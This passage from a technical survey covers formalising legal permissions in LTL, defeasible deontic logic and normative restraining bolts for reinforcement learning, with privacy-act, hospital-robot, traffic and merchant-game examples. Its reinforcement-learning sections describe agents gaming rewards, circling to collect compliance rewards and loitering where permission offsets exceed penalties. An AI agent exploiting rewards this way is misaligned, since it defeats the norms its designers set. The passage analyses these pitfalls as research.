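| Court order | What the company does | Verdict under the act | N1 to N4 | Class in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | collects nothing | compliant | satisfied | fully compliant |
| never | A, then B | weakly compliant | not satisfied | weakly compliant |
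| never | A and D, then B | violation | satisfied | violating |
| never | A only | violation | not satisfied | violating |
| never | D only | violation | not satisfied | violating |
| always | collects nothing | compliant | not satisfied | fully compliant |
| always | A only | compliant | not satisfied | fully compliant |

N1 to N4 give the right answer in three of the seven cases. In the last two rows, a company with a court order does nothing wrong, but N2 requires it to collect personal information and N4 requires it to add medical information. Neither case involves a compensated violation. This supports the reply's argument that the fault is in using F for permission, not in LTL.

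N1 also gives the wrong result when the court order comes after the first moment. Suppose a company has no order at moment 1, obtains one at moment 2, and at moment 3 collects personal information, which it keeps. This is legal, but N1 is false at moment 1 because there is no order yet and the company later collects information without destroying it. The reply's formulas check for an order at the moment of collection, so they class the trace as fully compliant. Governatori mentions that one could use U to confine a prohibition to an interval, which might repair N1, but he does not pursue it.

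Alechina and colleagues admit their treatment of B is crude. F B is true even if the company destroys the information ten years later, whereas a real act would probably set a time limit. They would also prefer to replace B with "the company does not read the information until it has destroyed it", which U expresses directly. They kept B only to make the comparison easier.

### What became of the permission

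In the act, medical collection (D) depends on whether collecting personal information (A) is permitted, which depends on a court order (C). The reply's formulas mention the court order but leave out the intermediate permission. To obtain G(¬C → ¬D), somebody had to infer that D requires a court order, because D is allowed only if A is permitted and A is permitted only if there is an order.

This makes no difference when we judge traces, but it matters when we ask about the act's wording. Imagine a second act, identical except for its third section, which forbids collecting medical information without a court order and does not mention any permission. Both acts allow and forbid exactly the same behaviour, so the same three formulas fit both.

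Suppose the legislature now adds consent as a second ground for collecting personal information. Write E for "the person concerned has consented". Under the original act, a clinic with a patient's consent is now permitted to collect personal information and therefore, by section 3, medical information too. Under the second act it may collect only the personal information, because the rule on medical information still demands an order. The compliance specifications now differ:

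- original act: G(¬C ∧ ¬E → ¬A ∧ ¬D)
- second act: G((¬C ∧ ¬E → ¬A) ∧ (¬C → ¬D))

A clinic that has consent but no order, and collects both kinds of information, satisfies the first formula but not the second. The two acts had the same specification before the amendment, so an engineer who had kept only that specification and not the text of the acts could not have known which of the two formulas to write.

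The hospital's two codes also had the same specification, but the permission that distinguished them, to use the lift, affected no trace. In the privacy act, the missing permission connects two prohibitions, and an amendment to one section can change what another section forbids.

### Who does the reasoning?

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that one could collect all the traces that do not breach the norms and construct temporal formulas from them, but he thought such an *ex post* analysis useless for two reasons. First, people would have to work out beforehand which norms apply when and which traces violate them. Second, because the formulas would come from the system's own traces, checking the system against them would always give a positive answer and would therefore be uninformative.

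The second reason does not apply to the reply, because Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the act, not from a company's traces. The formulas can therefore yield a negative result, and they did on his own example. A model checker could apply them to any other company's procedures.

The derivation of G(¬C → ¬D) shows that his first reason is sound. The same reason applies to N1 to N4, though to a lesser degree, because he had to decide by hand which permission overrides which prohibition and rewrite the formulas accordingly. The amendment on consent shows roughly how large the difference is.

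In the list of four norms, nobody has to edit anything. The drafter adds a norm, "if E, then A is permitted", and the fourth norm extends the permission to medical information. (In a rule language with priorities, she must also state that the new permission overrides the prohibition of A.)

The condition of N1 becomes ¬C ∧ ¬E, and that of N2 becomes C ∨ E. N3 and N4 stay the same because they connect medical information to personal information without mentioning the court order. In this respect they resemble the act more closely than the reply's formulas do, but they are still wrong. A company with neither an order nor consent that collects both kinds of information and destroys the personal part satisfies all four formulas both before and after the amendment.

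In the reply, all three formulas change. The drafter has to replace each of the six occurrences of C with C ∨ E. This is quick for an act with three sections, but in a long statute with many chains of permissions, the drafter would have to trace every chain that runs through the amended section.

The drafter could avoid most of this work by introducing an abbreviation. Let K stand for "the company may collect personal information", write all three formulas with K in place of C, and add the definition G(K ↔ C). The amendment then changes only the definition, to G(K ↔ C ∨ E). This is good practice, and it weakens the complaint about how much work changes take. It works because the drafter has reintroduced the permission under another name. As with any such added proposition, she still has to list every ground for K herself and recognise that section 3 refers to K and not to C.

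A program can also do this reasoning, by storing the norms in a language that has permissions and compiling them into LTL formulas. This answers the objection that people must do the reasoning, but the reasoning still happens outside LTL.

Governatori's complaint was a fair description of practice. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of software that checks business procedures against the law, found in a search that ran to September 2017. Model checking was the standard technique. Most of the frameworks relied on people to translate the legal text into a specification and resolve its ambiguities, and most of the studies did not consider changes in the law. The review covers many specification languages, so hand translation is not peculiar to temporal logic. It suggests that researchers have seldom measured how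 much work an amendment like the one on consent requires.

### When a compensated violation looks permitted

Governatori thought the problem extended beyond LTL and traced it to the idea of compensation. A company that collects personal information illegally and then destroys it ends up in a state that is less than ideal but, in his phrase, "(somehow) legal". In many logics, an act is permitted if it happens in at least one legal state. If the company's state counts as legal, the illegal collection is permitted in such a logic, and the fourth norm then permits the collection of medical information too.

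He conjectured that every logic that defines permission this way has its own version of the paradox. He also stated, without giving a derivation, that the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic, the textbook system. He left the careful analysis of existing logics to others.

The satisfiability query from the previous section is a convenient test case, since it also looks for an act in at least one acceptable trace. For the privacy act there are two specifications one might use. The strict one is the formula for fully compliant traces. The tolerant one covers fully and weakly compliant traces together:

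G(¬C → ¬D) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F B)

We add F(¬C ∧ A) to each specification to check whether a company may collect personal information without an order. The strict specification becomes unsatisfiable, so we correctly conclude that the collection is prohibited. The tolerant specification is still satisfiable, because the company can collect the information and destroy it afterwards. We would therefore wrongly conclude that the act permits the collection, as the conjecture predicts.

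The error about personal information does not spread to medical information, because the formulas contain no link between the two permissions. Adding F(¬C ∧ D) to either specification makes it unsatisfiable. The error would spread if someone applied section 3 by hand to the tolerant answer about personal information.

So the conjecture is right about this query if compensated violations count as legal. If only fully compliant traces count as legal, the query avoids the problem, and the weakly compliant traces need a separate formula, as in the reply.

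### What remains in dispute

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Governatori wrote in his conclusion that he had shown one LTL formalisation to be unsuitable, not that LTL could not represent the act. Alechina and colleagues agree that his formalisation is unsuitable. They wrote their note partly because other researchers were citing Governatori's paper as an argument against using temporal logic for norms in general.

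They do disagree about a stronger remark in the same conclusion, that any formalisation without permissions is bound to fail for the vast majority of real legal norms. The three formulas are a counterexample if a formalisation only has to classify traces correctly, since they contain no permission and classify every case correctly. The amendment on consent supports Governatori if a formalisation must also preserve how one rule depends on another. The reply aims only to meet the first requirement, by giving exact conditions on the traces that satisfy the norms.

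*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) again uses an example inspired by real norms in which LTL gives a result that conflicts with the legal understanding. In the abstract of a talk, Governatori argued more broadly that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or produces outcomes that conflict with the expected legal ones. The three formulas in the reply miss some aspects of normative reasoning, but their outcomes do not conflict with the expected legal ones, at least for this act.

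The reply does not seem to have changed Governatori's position. In *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, whose references run to 2018, he describes a compliance checker called Regorous and claims that it is free of the problems he had found in other formalisms. He cites the privacy-act paper but not the reply. Regorous also accepts a trace in which every violation has been made good, but its rule language has a separate operator for permission, and a permission has to come from a rule. The company would therefore gain no permission by destroying its illegally collected information, and section 3 would still forbid it to collect medical records.

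## Writing a permission as an exception inside a prohibition

When Governatori formalised the privacy act, he decided by hand that a court order overrides the ban on collecting personal information, and rewrote his formulas to reflect that. With defeasible deontic logic, a program can work out such overrides. In this logic, a conclusion holds unless a stronger or blocking rule defeats it, so a drafter can write a general prohibition once and add permissions separately. An engineer can then use the program to find what is prohibited in each situation and put the results into an LTL formula.

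### How a permission defeats a prohibition

The logic has three kinds of rule. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. The conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) normally follows from its conditions, but other rules can block it. A defeater (⇝) only blocks the conclusions of other rules. A letter after the arrow shows whether the rule concerns obligations (O) or facts (C).

Neufeld writes a prohibition as a defeasible rule and a strong permission as a defeater. Code A, which bans the hospital robot from the ward but lets it in with an escort, then looks like this:

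- r1: ⇒O ¬w
- r2: e ⇝O w

Rule r1 has no condition to the left of its arrow, so the prohibition applies everywhere. The defeater r2 applies only when the robot has an escort.

A theorem prover takes these rules and the facts of a situation and attaches tags to statements. The tag +∂O ¬w means that the prover has shown, defeasibly, that the robot must stay out of the ward. The tag −∂O ¬w means that the prover has established that no such proof exists. Tags with C instead of O concern what is true, and tags with Δ instead of ∂ concern what can be proved from facts and strict rules alone.

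Neufeld sets out the exact conditions in the dissertation. If facts and strict rules do not already settle the matter, the prover attaches +∂O ¬w when both of these hold:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for ¬w applies, meaning that the prover can prove its conditions.
2. Every rule for w either does not apply or is weaker than some strict or defeasible rule for ¬w that does apply.

If the robot is alone, r1 applies and r2 does not, so the prover attaches +∂O ¬w. If a nurse is with it, r2 applies and no rule for ¬w is stronger, so the second condition fails and the tag is −∂O ¬w. Neufeld reads this tag as a weak permission to be in the ward, meaning that the code does not entail a prohibition.

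The drafter did not have to rank r2 above r1. When two conflicting rules have no ranking, neither conclusion follows, and a defeater only has to block the other rule's conclusion. If the drafter ranked r1 above r2, the permission would have no effect.

Writing the permission as an obligation rule, e ⇒O w, would turn it into a requirement. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* illustrates this with a road sign that permits U-turns at traffic lights. If the sign is represented by an obligation rule that outranks the general ban, drivers who see it are obliged to make a U-turn. In the hospital, a nurse's arrival would oblige the robot to enter the ward. Translating the permission into LTL as G(e → w) makes the same mistake.

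The same paper also has permissive rules, such as e ⇒P w. Like defeaters, these rules attack prohibitions, but they also produce a conclusion, P w, that other rules can use as a condition. The ranking matters for permissive rules, because a tie leaves both the prohibition and P w unproved. In the paper's example from Australian consumer law, one rule forbids credit activities, another permits them to holders of a credit licence, and the permission ranks above the prohibition.

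Priorities also handle exceptions to exceptions. Suppose the hospital decides that when the ward is closed because of an infection (c), even escorted robots must stay out. Later it lets escorted robots through the closure if they carry emergency medicine (m). The drafter adds two rules and one ranking:

- r3: c ⇒O ¬w, with r3 stronger than r2
- r4: e, m ⇝O w

| Escort | Ward closed | Emergency medicine | Being in the ward |
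|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | prohibited, because neither r2 nor r4 applies |
| yes | no | either | not prohibited, because r2 blocks r1 |
| yes | yes | no | prohibited, because r3 defeats r2 |
| yes | yes | yes | not prohibited, because r4 blocks r1 and r3 |

Throughout these changes r1 and r2 stay as they were.

### Moving the exception into the formula

LTL has neither defeaters nor priorities, so an exception has to go into the condition of the obligation. Neufeld and colleagues replace the pair O(p|⊤) and Ps(¬p|q) with the single obligation O(p|¬q), whose compliance specification is

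G(¬q → p)

For the robot, p is ¬w and q is e, which gives the familiar G(¬e → ¬w). The method extends to an obligation that has a condition r of its own and several permissions, with conditions q1 to qn:

G(r ∧ ¬q1 ∧ … ∧ ¬qn → p)

Conflicts between obligations work in the same way. If O(p|q) takes priority over O(¬p|r), the first stays as it is and the second becomes O(¬p|r ∧ ¬q).

The added condition, or guard, must be inside the scope of the G operator. Governatori's formula N1 has its guard outside, so it fails when a court order comes late.

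Neufeld and colleagues call this way of encoding exceptions tedious but not impossible. The tedium comes mostly from exceptions to exceptions, since the guard has to spell out the combined effect of all the rules and rankings. With r3 and r4 added, the robot's specification becomes

G((¬e ∨ (c ∧ ¬m)) → ¬w)

The drafter could add r4 to the rule base without changing the other rules, but to make the same change in the formula, she has to see that the medicine matters only during a closure and put ¬m inside the bracket with c.

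### Passing on the right

Traffic law contains many exceptions of this kind. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes temporal-logic versions of rules from the German traffic code and elsewhere. One such version comes from *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), in which Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, look for exceptions in the legal text, and add the negation of each exception to the premise.

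German drivers may normally overtake only on the left. Following court rulings, Esterle and colleagues treat passing another vehicle as overtaking it. Their conclusion for this rule is

¬(behind ∧ X(behind U right U in-front))

It rules out being behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. The law permits this in several situations, including dense traffic, lanes that branch off the main carriageway, and acceleration lanes. It also permits it on roads with several marked lanes in built-up areas, unless the road is a motorway. The printed premise is

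¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ ¬built-up ∨ motorway

The motorway clause is an exception to the exception for built-up areas, so it belongs in a bracket with ¬built-up. Without brackets, the usual convention is to group the "and"s before the "or". The premise is then true on every motorway, and the formula forbids passing on the right there even in dense traffic or from an acceleration lane, both of which the law allows. The legal analysis in the paper makes the intended meaning clear:

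¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)

A person who has read that analysis will supply the brackets, but a program that reads only the formula will not.

The paper's legal analysis also lists an exception for deceleration lanes, where vehicles may pass slow or stationary traffic at moderate speed. The formula has no proposition for these lanes, although the one for dense traffic may cover some cases.

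How often an exception to a prohibition applies also depends on how the engineer measures its condition. In their tests, Esterle and colleagues counted traffic as dense when at least eight other road users were within 20 metres. With a threshold of ten, the car would have permission to pass on the right less often. A project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) formalised 111 rules from the same traffic code and dealt with vague terms by writing each rule twice. One version safely detects that a driver has satisfied the rule, and the other that the driver has violated it.

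### Getting the formula from a theorem prover

Neufeld warns that people who translate norms into LTL by hand may make mistakes, and the missing brackets bear this out. The procedure that Neufeld and colleagues published in 2022 leaves the exceptions to a theorem prover. It takes a code written in defeasible deontic logic and a list of the labels that a state can carry, and then does the following for every possible set of labels:

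1. It treats the labels in the set as true and all the others as false.
2. It asks the prover for every p that is obligatory in such a state, meaning every p with the tag +∂O p.
3. If any of these also has the tag −∂C p, so that the prover cannot show p to be true, it puts the set on a list of bad states.

The compliance specification then forbids every state on the list. Under Code A, the labels w, e and l give eight sets, with these results:

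| Labels present | Obligation | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|
| none, or l | ¬w | no, because w is false |
| e, or e and l | none | no |
| w, or w and l | ¬w | yes |
| w and e, or all three | none | no |

The two bad sets give

G ¬(w ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬l) ∧ G ¬(w ∧ ¬e ∧ l)

which simplifies to G(¬e → ¬w).

The formula preserves the permission only because it includes ¬e. In the general formula that Neufeld and colleagues give, each part lists only the labels present in a bad set. The set containing just w would then contribute G ¬w, which also forbids escorted visits. Leaving out the absent labels is safe when adding a label can never make a bad state acceptable. But adding e to w does make it acceptable, and the same is true of any permission that requires a label to be present.

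Neufeld and colleagues prove that the formula is a compliance specification for any code whose norms refer only to labels or to terms defined from labels. The proof holds for a code like the robot's only if the absent labels are included.

Many norms concern actions, which are not labels. If a driver must stop at a red light, every state with a red light looks bad, because the prover cannot show that the driver stops. If nobody may drink while driving, no state looks bad, although a driver who drinks breaks the rule. A second algorithm therefore rechecks each label set with one action added at a time. If an action meets all the obligations in a bad state, the algorithm takes the state off the list and makes the action mandatory there. If an action breaks an obligation in an acceptable state, the algorithm prohibits the action there.

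To get these results into LTL, the engineer describes each action by the change it makes to the labels. Neufeld's example describes stopping as driving at one moment and not driving at the next, and drinking as being sober at one moment and not at the next. The two rules become

- G(red-light → (driving ∧ X ¬driving))
- G(driving → ¬(sober ∧ X ¬sober))

As printed, the second algorithm can also remove a choice that the code leaves open. Suppose the robot is blocking a doorway and must clear it, and can do so by rolling either forwards or backwards. The move that the algorithm tries first takes the state off the bad list and becomes mandatory. The other move then violates the formula if it leads to different labels, although no norm forbids it.

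### The number of prover calls

The first algorithm calls the prover once for each set of labels, so n labels require 2ⁿ calls, or eight for the robot's three labels. Neufeld and colleagues tested the procedure on a small game whose states can carry 29 labels, which gives 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 sets. At a thousand calls a second, checking them all would take more than six days. Classifying the actions requires another call for every combination of a label set and an action.

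Each call takes little time, since the prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, and the procedure runs only once, before training starts. In the dissertation, Neufeld suggests reducing the work much further by keeping only the labels that appear in the norms. Only two of the 29 labels appear in the simplest code for the game, so four sets are enough. This helps with a short code for a complicated world, but it helps less with a long code, since forty relevant labels would still require about a trillion calls.

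### The environmentally friendly merchant

In the game, a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, gathering wood and ore on the way. To get wood, it first extracts it from a tree, which leaves the wood lying in the cell, and then picks it up. It earns rewards for extracting resources, for picking them up and for delivering them. The first code has four norms:

- The merchant must be environmentally friendly.
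- Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly.
- Picking up wood counts as deforestation.
- The merchant may pick up wood if it is carrying none, which is the strong permission Ps(pickup|¬has_wood).

The second and third are constitutive norms, which define what counts as what but don't require anything. A default rule also treats the merchant as environmentally friendly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

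The permission is about picking up wood and the obligation is about being environmentally friendly, so in the dissertation's version the permission acts at an earlier step in the reasoning instead of attacking the obligation directly. If the merchant is already carrying wood and picks up more, the prover derives that it has picked up wood and that this is deforestation. The prover can then no longer derive that the merchant is environmentally friendly, so it reports a violation. If the merchant is carrying none, the permission triggers a defeater that stops the prover from deriving that the merchant has picked anything up. Nothing then counts as deforestation, and the merchant is environmentally friendly by default.

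This gives the right verdict, but it does so by dropping the permitted act from the reasoning. If the code also required the merchant to pay a fee for every piece of wood it picked up, the prover would not derive that it owes the fee for the first piece.

Neufeld and colleagues describe picking up wood as a change from at_wood, "there is wood in this cell", to at_collected, which is true after the merchant has picked something up and before it moves on. With the brackets balanced, the resulting formula is

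G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected))

If the merchant is carrying wood and there is wood in its cell, it must not pick that wood up. The permission is represented only by has_wood in the condition.

On the best path that satisfies this formula, the merchant arrives at the market with exactly one piece of wood. It still extracts wood from other trees and leaves it there, because extraction earns a small reward and this code does not forbid it. The merchant takes the same path under a normative supervisor, a program that runs the theorem prover before each move and removes the actions that break a norm.

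This agreement is limited evidence that the method works in practice. TEMPEST, the tool for building shields, was still under development, so Neufeld and colleagues chose the best path by hand from those that satisfy the formula, and no agent learned or acted under it. The game also had only one map and no element of chance. On that map, compiling the norms in advance and checking them at every move did lead to the same best path.

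### When permission to pick up brings permission to extract

In a second version of the code, extracting wood from a tree also counts as deforestation. To balance this, a new norm makes one permission depend on another: if the merchant may pick up wood, it may also extract wood. The privacy act has the same structure.

The prover has no difficulty with this norm, because it can derive a permission and use it as the condition of another rule. For this code, the procedure keeps the formula for picking up wood and adds one for extracting it:

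G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood))

Both formulas depend on has_wood, but the link between the two permissions has disappeared. Alechina and colleagues had to work out by hand that collecting medical information requires a court order, but here the prover does the equivalent step. If the condition for picking up wood changed, rerunning the procedure would also update the condition for extracting it.

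The best path again matches the supervisor's, and the merchant now extracts and picks up wood from only one tree. However, the new formula forbids more than the code does, because it describes extraction as "a tree in this cell now, wood in this cell next". Suppose the merchant is carrying wood and standing beside a tree, and the next cell already has wood lying in it. Walking into that cell produces the same change of labels as extracting wood, so the formula forbids the step, although the merchant would not touch the tree. Neufeld and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not report it happening on their map.

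The prover reasoned correctly about the permissions, but the description of the action was at fault. According to Neufeld, a reliable description must be unique to its action and fit every outcome the action can have. Labelling the actions themselves would avoid the problem, but the learning method would have to support such labels.

### Changing a permission and explaining it

If the hospital withdraws the permission to bring emergency medicine into a closed ward, an engineer must delete r4 from the rule base, rerun the procedure to produce a new LTL specification, and update any shield or policy built from the old formula. A supervisor that consults the rules at every move needs only the new rule base, but it has to keep calling the prover for as long as the robot operates.

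The compiled formula also omits the reasons for its restrictions and exceptions. Neufeld notes that the merchant's formulas mention neither deforestation nor the duty to be environmentally friendly, which makes it harder to see why the restrictions exist. Similarly, if an escorted robot carries emergency medicine into an open ward, r2 and r4 each permit the visit, but G((¬e ∨ (c ∧ ¬m)) → ¬w) shows only that the visit is not a violation.

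Even the simpler formula G(¬e → ¬w) does not show whether the hospital banned the robot and then allowed escorted visits, as in Code A, or banned only unescorted visits, with the single norm O(¬w|¬e).

An engineer can recover the reasons by keeping the rule base alongside the formula. If somebody questions a visit, she gives the prover the labels from that moment and checks which rules applied to see what blocked the prohibition. This takes one prover call instead of 2ⁿ, but the rules on file must be the ones she compiled into the formula.

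## Permissions as offsets to penalties in reinforcement learning

A compiled LTL formula gives one verdict on a whole trace, and a permission appears in it only as a guard. Reinforcement learning agents learn from numerical rewards, so a designer can instead give each norm its own formula and its own reward or penalty. The agent then receives a penalty for violating a prohibition, and an applicable permission adds a reward that offsets the penalty.

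The method adapts the restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) pairs rewards with formulas in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. The agent keeps the rewards for its own task and earns an extra reward whenever its trace so far satisfies one of the formulas.

### Why rewarding compliance fails

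Rewarding an agent for satisfying a compliance specification is the obvious way to use a restraining bolt for norms, but it backfires when the norms are conditional, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). G(q → p) is true of any trace on which q has not yet happened, so the agent collects the reward at every step, even when the norm does not apply. In their experiments, agents went round in circles to keep collecting the reward.

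They work through a small example with the merchant from the previous section. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers to market. A bolt adds r points per step for satisfying G(at_tree → ¬extract), which bans taking wood. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack it, and it has three options worth comparing:

- obey the ban and deliver only ore;
- ignore the ban and deliver ore and wood;
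- stay among the bandits, attempting escapes that always fail, and collect r until the episode ends.

With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less. Obeying beats ignoring the ban only if r is above 103.14, and beats staying put only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r makes obeying the best option. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, calls the tendency to delay "procrastination".

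### A penalty and its repayment

Neufeld and colleagues give no reward for compliance and penalize violations. Their normative restraining bolt pairs each norm's violation specification with a penalty, so the obligation O(p|q) becomes F(q ∧ ¬p) with reward −r. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily brings a sanction.

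The learner now works with one automaton per formula, and its reward at each step is

task reward + the payments of all automata that reach a final state at that step.

The automata read the agent's actions as well as the labels of states, so a norm can directly forbid extracting wood. In the 2022 merchant study, Neufeld and colleagues had to describe extraction by its effects instead.

Now suppose the code forbids α when β₁ holds, but permits it when β₂ holds too. The bolt contains two pairs:

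- F(α ∧ β₁), with payment −r
- F(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂), with payment +r

If the agent does α while both conditions hold, both formulas are true, and the penalty and the offsetting reward cancel. Neufeld and colleagues treat permissions only as exceptions of this kind, and they note that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mimamsa does the same. Their formal definition of a normative bolt allows only negative rewards, so the offsetting reward is, strictly speaking, an addition to it.

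In their test, the code forbids the merchant to extract wood but permits it when the merchant is carrying none:

- F(at_tree ∧ extract), with payment −100
- F(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood), with payment +100

After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant extracts wood once, and Neufeld and colleagues report that it obeys the norms and acts optimally. A single guarded formula, F(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ has_wood), with a penalty of 100 would produce the same net penalties. But the offset gives the permission its own entry, which lets a designer change it without changing the prohibition.

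### Resetting the automata

The automaton for F(at_tree ∧ extract) has two states, which we can call "waiting" and "detected". Once it reaches "detected" it stays there, because an "eventually" formula remains true after the event. Without a reset, the merchant would lose 100 points at every later step. Neufeld and colleagues therefore return the automaton to "waiting" immediately after each detection, and do the same for the permission's automaton.

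The reset matters even when the charges and repayments cancel. The table applies the definitions to a merchant that takes wood twice.

| Step | What the merchant does | Payment with reset | Payment without reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | extracts wood, carrying none | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 2 | walks on | 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | extracts wood, already carrying some | −100 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
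| 4 | walks on | 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 |

Without the reset, using the permission once would make every later extraction free.

The same mechanism lets the agent resume obeying a norm after breaking it. In another test, the merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. It has to cross one dangerous area but avoids a second, even though crossing that one would bring more resources. Neufeld and colleagues point out that without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area, since it would have incurred the penalty either way.

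A prohibition that lasts until a deadline needs a different reset because it is still in force after a breach. Its automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, and the agent receives another penalty for each further step in breach.

### When the payments do not cancel

The merchant has one prohibition and one permission. The prohibition's penalty and the permission's offsetting reward are equal in size and apply at the same moment. In larger codes, penalties and rewards may not match this closely. The following calculations are derived from the definitions, not from experiments.

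The hospital robot from the previous section has two prohibitions (r1 always, r3 when the ward is closed) and two permissions (r2 with an escort, r4 with an escort and emergency medicine). A designer could assign a reward of −100 to each prohibition and +100 to each permission.

| Escort | Ward closed | Emergency medicine | Payment for being in the ward | Status under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
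| no | no | either | −100 | prohibited |
| no | yes | either | −100 − 100 = −200 | prohibited |
| yes | no | no | −100 + 100 = 0 | not prohibited |
| yes | no | yes | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | not prohibited |
| yes | yes | no | −100 + 100 − 100 = −100 | prohibited |
| yes | yes | yes | −100 + 100 − 100 + 100 = 0 | not prohibited |

The problem is in the fourth row, where an escorted robot with emergency medicine is in an open ward. It has two permissions and only one prohibition to offset, so it earns 100 points for being there. The extra permission was harmless in defeasible deontic logic because a second defeater changes nothing, but in reinforcement learning the rewards for each permission are added together.

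Since the automata reset, the robot earns the 100 points again at every moment it stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever would be worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 points. The overlap therefore gives the robot a reason to loiter for rewards, which the normative bolt was supposed to prevent.

The designer can fix this by limiting r4 to closed wards, with the formula F(w ∧ e ∧ m ∧ c). The total in the fourth row is then 0, and the other rows do not change. But she has to notice the overlap first, so even with offsets she still has to work out how the permissions interact.

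A penalty and its offset can also fail to cancel because their sizes or timing differ. If a designer lowers the penalty for extracting wood from 100 points to 88.1 but leaves the offset at 100, the merchant gains 11.9 points for each permitted extraction. Timing matters if the robot may enter the ward only if it reports to the nurses' station afterwards, and it gets its 100 points back when it reports, five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the offset is worth about 59 points at the time of entry, so a permitted visit still carries a net penalty of about 41. The exception formulas in the 2024 paper avoid this timing problem because they test only conditions that hold at the moment of the act.

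A permission with no penalty to offset causes a worse problem. Code B permits the robot to use the staff lift, which no norm forbids. Adding F l with a reward of +100 would encourage the robot to ride in the lift all day. The designer therefore has to leave that permission out, so Codes A and B produce the same bolt, just as they had the same compliance specification.

An offset works as a permission when the rewards and penalties from norms add up to exactly zero when the agent performs the act. The task rewards alone then decide whether the agent does it. A weak permission should work this way, although the total is the same as if no norm had mentioned the act. If the total is positive, the agent has an incentive to do something it was merely allowed to do. If that incentive outweighs everything the agent could gain by doing something else, the permission has in effect become an order,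 as it did in the translation F w. If the total is negative but smaller in magnitude than the full penalty, the act is still penalized as a violation, but less heavily.

An earlier paper on weighted norms, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), used penalties of this last kind. It gave each LTL norm a weight and let the agent suspend a norm for a step by incurring that weight as a penalty. In one simulation, a vacuum-cleaning robot finds a puddle that would damage it. Keeping the rooms clean has weight 1 and avoiding damage has weight 200, so the robot waits three steps for the puddle to evaporate, with a discounted penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. This resolves a conflict between two obligations but doesn't represent a permission, which would let the robot leave the puddle alone without any penalty. Every norm in the system is an obligation,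 and the paper leaves deontic operators to future work.

*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes a bolt that allows a violation whenever the values underlying the norms justify it, because a code may not cover every circumstance in which violations arise. Unlike an exception written into the code, the bolt doesn't require a norm that permits the act in advance.

### Computing the weights

The penalties in the 2024 tests came from trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute them instead. MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a separate value estimate for its task and for each norm.

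The designer of an ordered normative restraining bolt ranks the norms. An algorithm first finds the policies that are best under some choice of penalties. From these it selects the policy by minimising violations of the top norm, then violations of the next norm among the policies that remain, and so on. A linear program then looks for the smallest total of penalties that makes the selected policy better than all the others by a fixed margin.

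A higher-priority norm does not necessarily have a larger penalty. In one test, the merchant's first priority is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. The computed penalties are 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out, but with both norms it crosses the one dangerous area that blocks its way and avoids the other. The computation for these two norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory.

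Ordered bolts still treat permissions only as exceptions. The linear program allows only positive weights, which are penalties, so it cannot compute an offset. It gives a weight of 88.1 for the ban on extracting wood, and Neufeld and colleagues then assign the same figure to the permission with the opposite sign.

The paper's guarantee also does not cover the permission. Under the theorem for norms that do not conflict, a maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted number of times each violation specification comes true. But F(at_tree ∧ extract) comes true whenever the merchant extracts wood, even with permission. A policy that minimised this count would never extract wood, whereas the merchant in the experiment uses its permission. With the guarded formula F(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ has_wood), the count would include only real violations and the theorem would apply.

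### Switching norms on and off

Because each norm has its own estimate of value, the agent can stop taking a norm into account without retraining. At step t in state s, it chooses the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ f(i, t) Qᵢ(s, a)

where Q is the expected value of the task rewards and Qᵢ is minus the expected discounted number of times formula i will come true. The switch f(i, t) is 1 if norm i is in force at step t and 0 if it is not.

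Neufeld and colleagues test this with a permission that begins at step 15. The merchant passes a tree without extracting wood while the permission is inactive, extracts wood from a second tree once it is active, and obeys the ban from then on. The payment for extracting wood while carrying none depends on both switches:

| Ban | Permission | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | −88.1 |
| on | on | −88.1 + 88.1 = 0 |
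| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | +88.1 |

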